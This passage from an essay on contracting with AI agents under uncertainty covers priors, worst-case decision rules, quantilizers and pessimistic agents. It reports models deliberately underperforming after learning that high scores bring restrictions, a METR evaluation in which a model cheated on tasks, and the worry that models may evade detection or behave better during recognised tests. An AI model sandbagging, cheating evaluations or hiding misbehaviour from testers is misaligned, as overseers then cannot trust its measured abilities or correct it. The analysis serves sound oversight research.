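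Some evidence suggests that AI systems conceal abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately scored worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Such a system's apparent abilities depend on the principal's rules, so she cannot treat them as drawn at random before she chose those rules.

Concealment also makes the behavior of identical copies weaker evidence of what an agent can do. A copy may decline a free action under one contract in the hope of better terms later, so the principal cannot conclude that the action is unavailable just because the copy did not take it.

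### Whether usable priors exist

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to quantify an AI system's abilities. METR measures a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. The result depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts in which the system cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
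|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The last is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. A cautious principal would use the lowest estimate if she needs the system to do useful work, but the highest if she fears what it could do with the same skills.

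METR could still judge from benchmark scores that OpenAI provided and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the system was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. So a principal may have a prior that is good enough for a broad question like this but not precise enough to choose between shares of 0.04 and 0.2.

The evidence can also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to evade detection.

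A Bayesian can follow this reasoning. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is harmless, a 40 per cent chance that it misbehaves openly and a 10 per cent chance that it conceals its misbehaviour. A harmless or concealing system produces a clean test report 95 per cent of the time, and an openly misbehaving one does so 20 per cent of the time. After a clean report, the probability of either kind of misbehaviour falls from 50 to about 27 per cent, but the probability of concealed misbehaviour rises from 10 to about 15 per cent.

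If concealment is much more dangerous than open misbehaviour, the clean report could make the system less attractive to use. She cannot use the tests to set her initial probability of concealment, because a harmless system and a concealing one do equally well on them.

Priors are easier to use when the possibilities form a short list. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal does not know how the agent believes the world works, but she has a finite set of candidate models and learns from the agent's responses which one fits. This approach could work for a system whose designer understands its possible errors, but it offers no protection if the agent's model is missing from the set.

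Refusing to use a prior can also lead a principal to reject a valuable system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calculates the expected value of delegating to an AI and shows that a capable but misaligned system can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can handle few problems. For example, a system that earns 3 on each of 100 problems is worth more than one that earns 10 on each of 10. A max-min principal would reject the first system if it might do serious harm on even one problem, however unlikely that harm was.

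### Worst-case proposals in AI theory

AI theorists have also applied worst-case reasoning to designing the agent itself. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a human might try. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of always taking the best.

Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous and $q$ is 1 per cent. Even if disastrous plans score among the highest, the quantilizer chooses one with probability at most one in ten thousand. An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan might choose one every time. Taking the best of 100 random plans has the same upper limit on risk as the quantilizer, so again the danger grows with the amount of selection.

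The same limit applies to excellent plans. If one plan in ten thousand is excellent, the quantilizer selects one at most 1 per cent of the time. Dividing $q$ by ten would raise both limits tenfold. The loss from using the method is therefore greatest when ordinary human plans are not good enough, which is often why someone wants a more capable system.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter propose a pessimistic agent that learns from a human mentor. The agent weights each model of the world by how well that model fits experience, and collects the most plausible models until their combined weight reaches a chosen level. It then judges each plan by the model in this set under which the plan does worst, and lets the mentor act when its own prospects look poor.

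If the true model is among those it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent eventually does about as well as its mentor or better. It is also very unlikely to be the first to cause any particular kind of event. This helps it avoid new kinds of disaster, but also discourages beneficial actions that nobody has tried. The theoretical version would need far too much computation to run.

Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* deals with the possibility that none of the models an agent considers is true. An agent is usually much simpler than the world around it, so it cannot expect to describe that world completely. Kosoy lets each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, which can leave parts of the world undescribed. The agent then chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest.

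How pessimistic such an agent is under the max-min rule depends on which priors it admits. Hurwicz's rule puts some weight on the best case, and max-min with a smaller set of priors can lead to the same choice. In the running example, Hurwicz's rule with a quarter of the weight on the best case gave a share of 0.155. A max-min principal chooses the same share if every prior in her set gives a probability of one quarter to an agent that can produce 200 for free, and she treats everything else as unknown. The agent's designer therefore still has to decide what to guard against when choosing the set of priors.

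### Reversibility, repetition and evidence

Whether the principal can undo a loss may matter more than whether anyone intended it. Suppose she uses an agent for 100 rounds, and in each round there is some chance that the agent has a free action that yields almost nothing. As before, a share of 0.2 earns her 80 in every round, while a share of 0.04 earns her 96 if that action is unavailable and almost nothing if it is available.

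If a bad round costs the principal only that round's income, the threshold chance is still 1/6. If it also ends the arrangement, the lower share is better only when the chance is below about 0.4 per cent per round.

A Bayesian can make this calculation too, so an irreversible loss is not by itself a reason to use the max-min criterion. But it is hard to know whether the chance is below 0.4 per cent. After 100 tests without a bad result, it could still be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The principal would need about 800 clean tests to bring this limit below 0.4 per cent, and they would have to resemble real use. The tests would be much weaker evidence if the agent could recognise them and behave better during them. The max-min share is easier to defend when a loss is permanent and the principal cannot get such evidence.

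Repeated use favours the Bayesian criterion when each failure is small and visible. A firm that uses an agent for thousands of coding tasks and can check the results can test different shares, as a firm with many salespeople can. However, trials on copies of one system are not independent. If the copies all have the same hidden action, they may all take it when the same opportunity arises, so the firm should not count on good results from some copies to offset bad ones from others.

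Changing the agent's share may not be enough if the possible loss is much larger than the value of the work, or if the principal cannot limit what the agent would gain from a harmful action. She can instead restrict the agent's permissions so that it cannot take the action, or decline to use the system.

Minimax regret suits tasks where the principal knows the value of the best possible result, such as a translation with a fixed price. For a general-purpose system, she may have to guess that value, and the share that minimizes her maximum regret can depend heavily on the guess.
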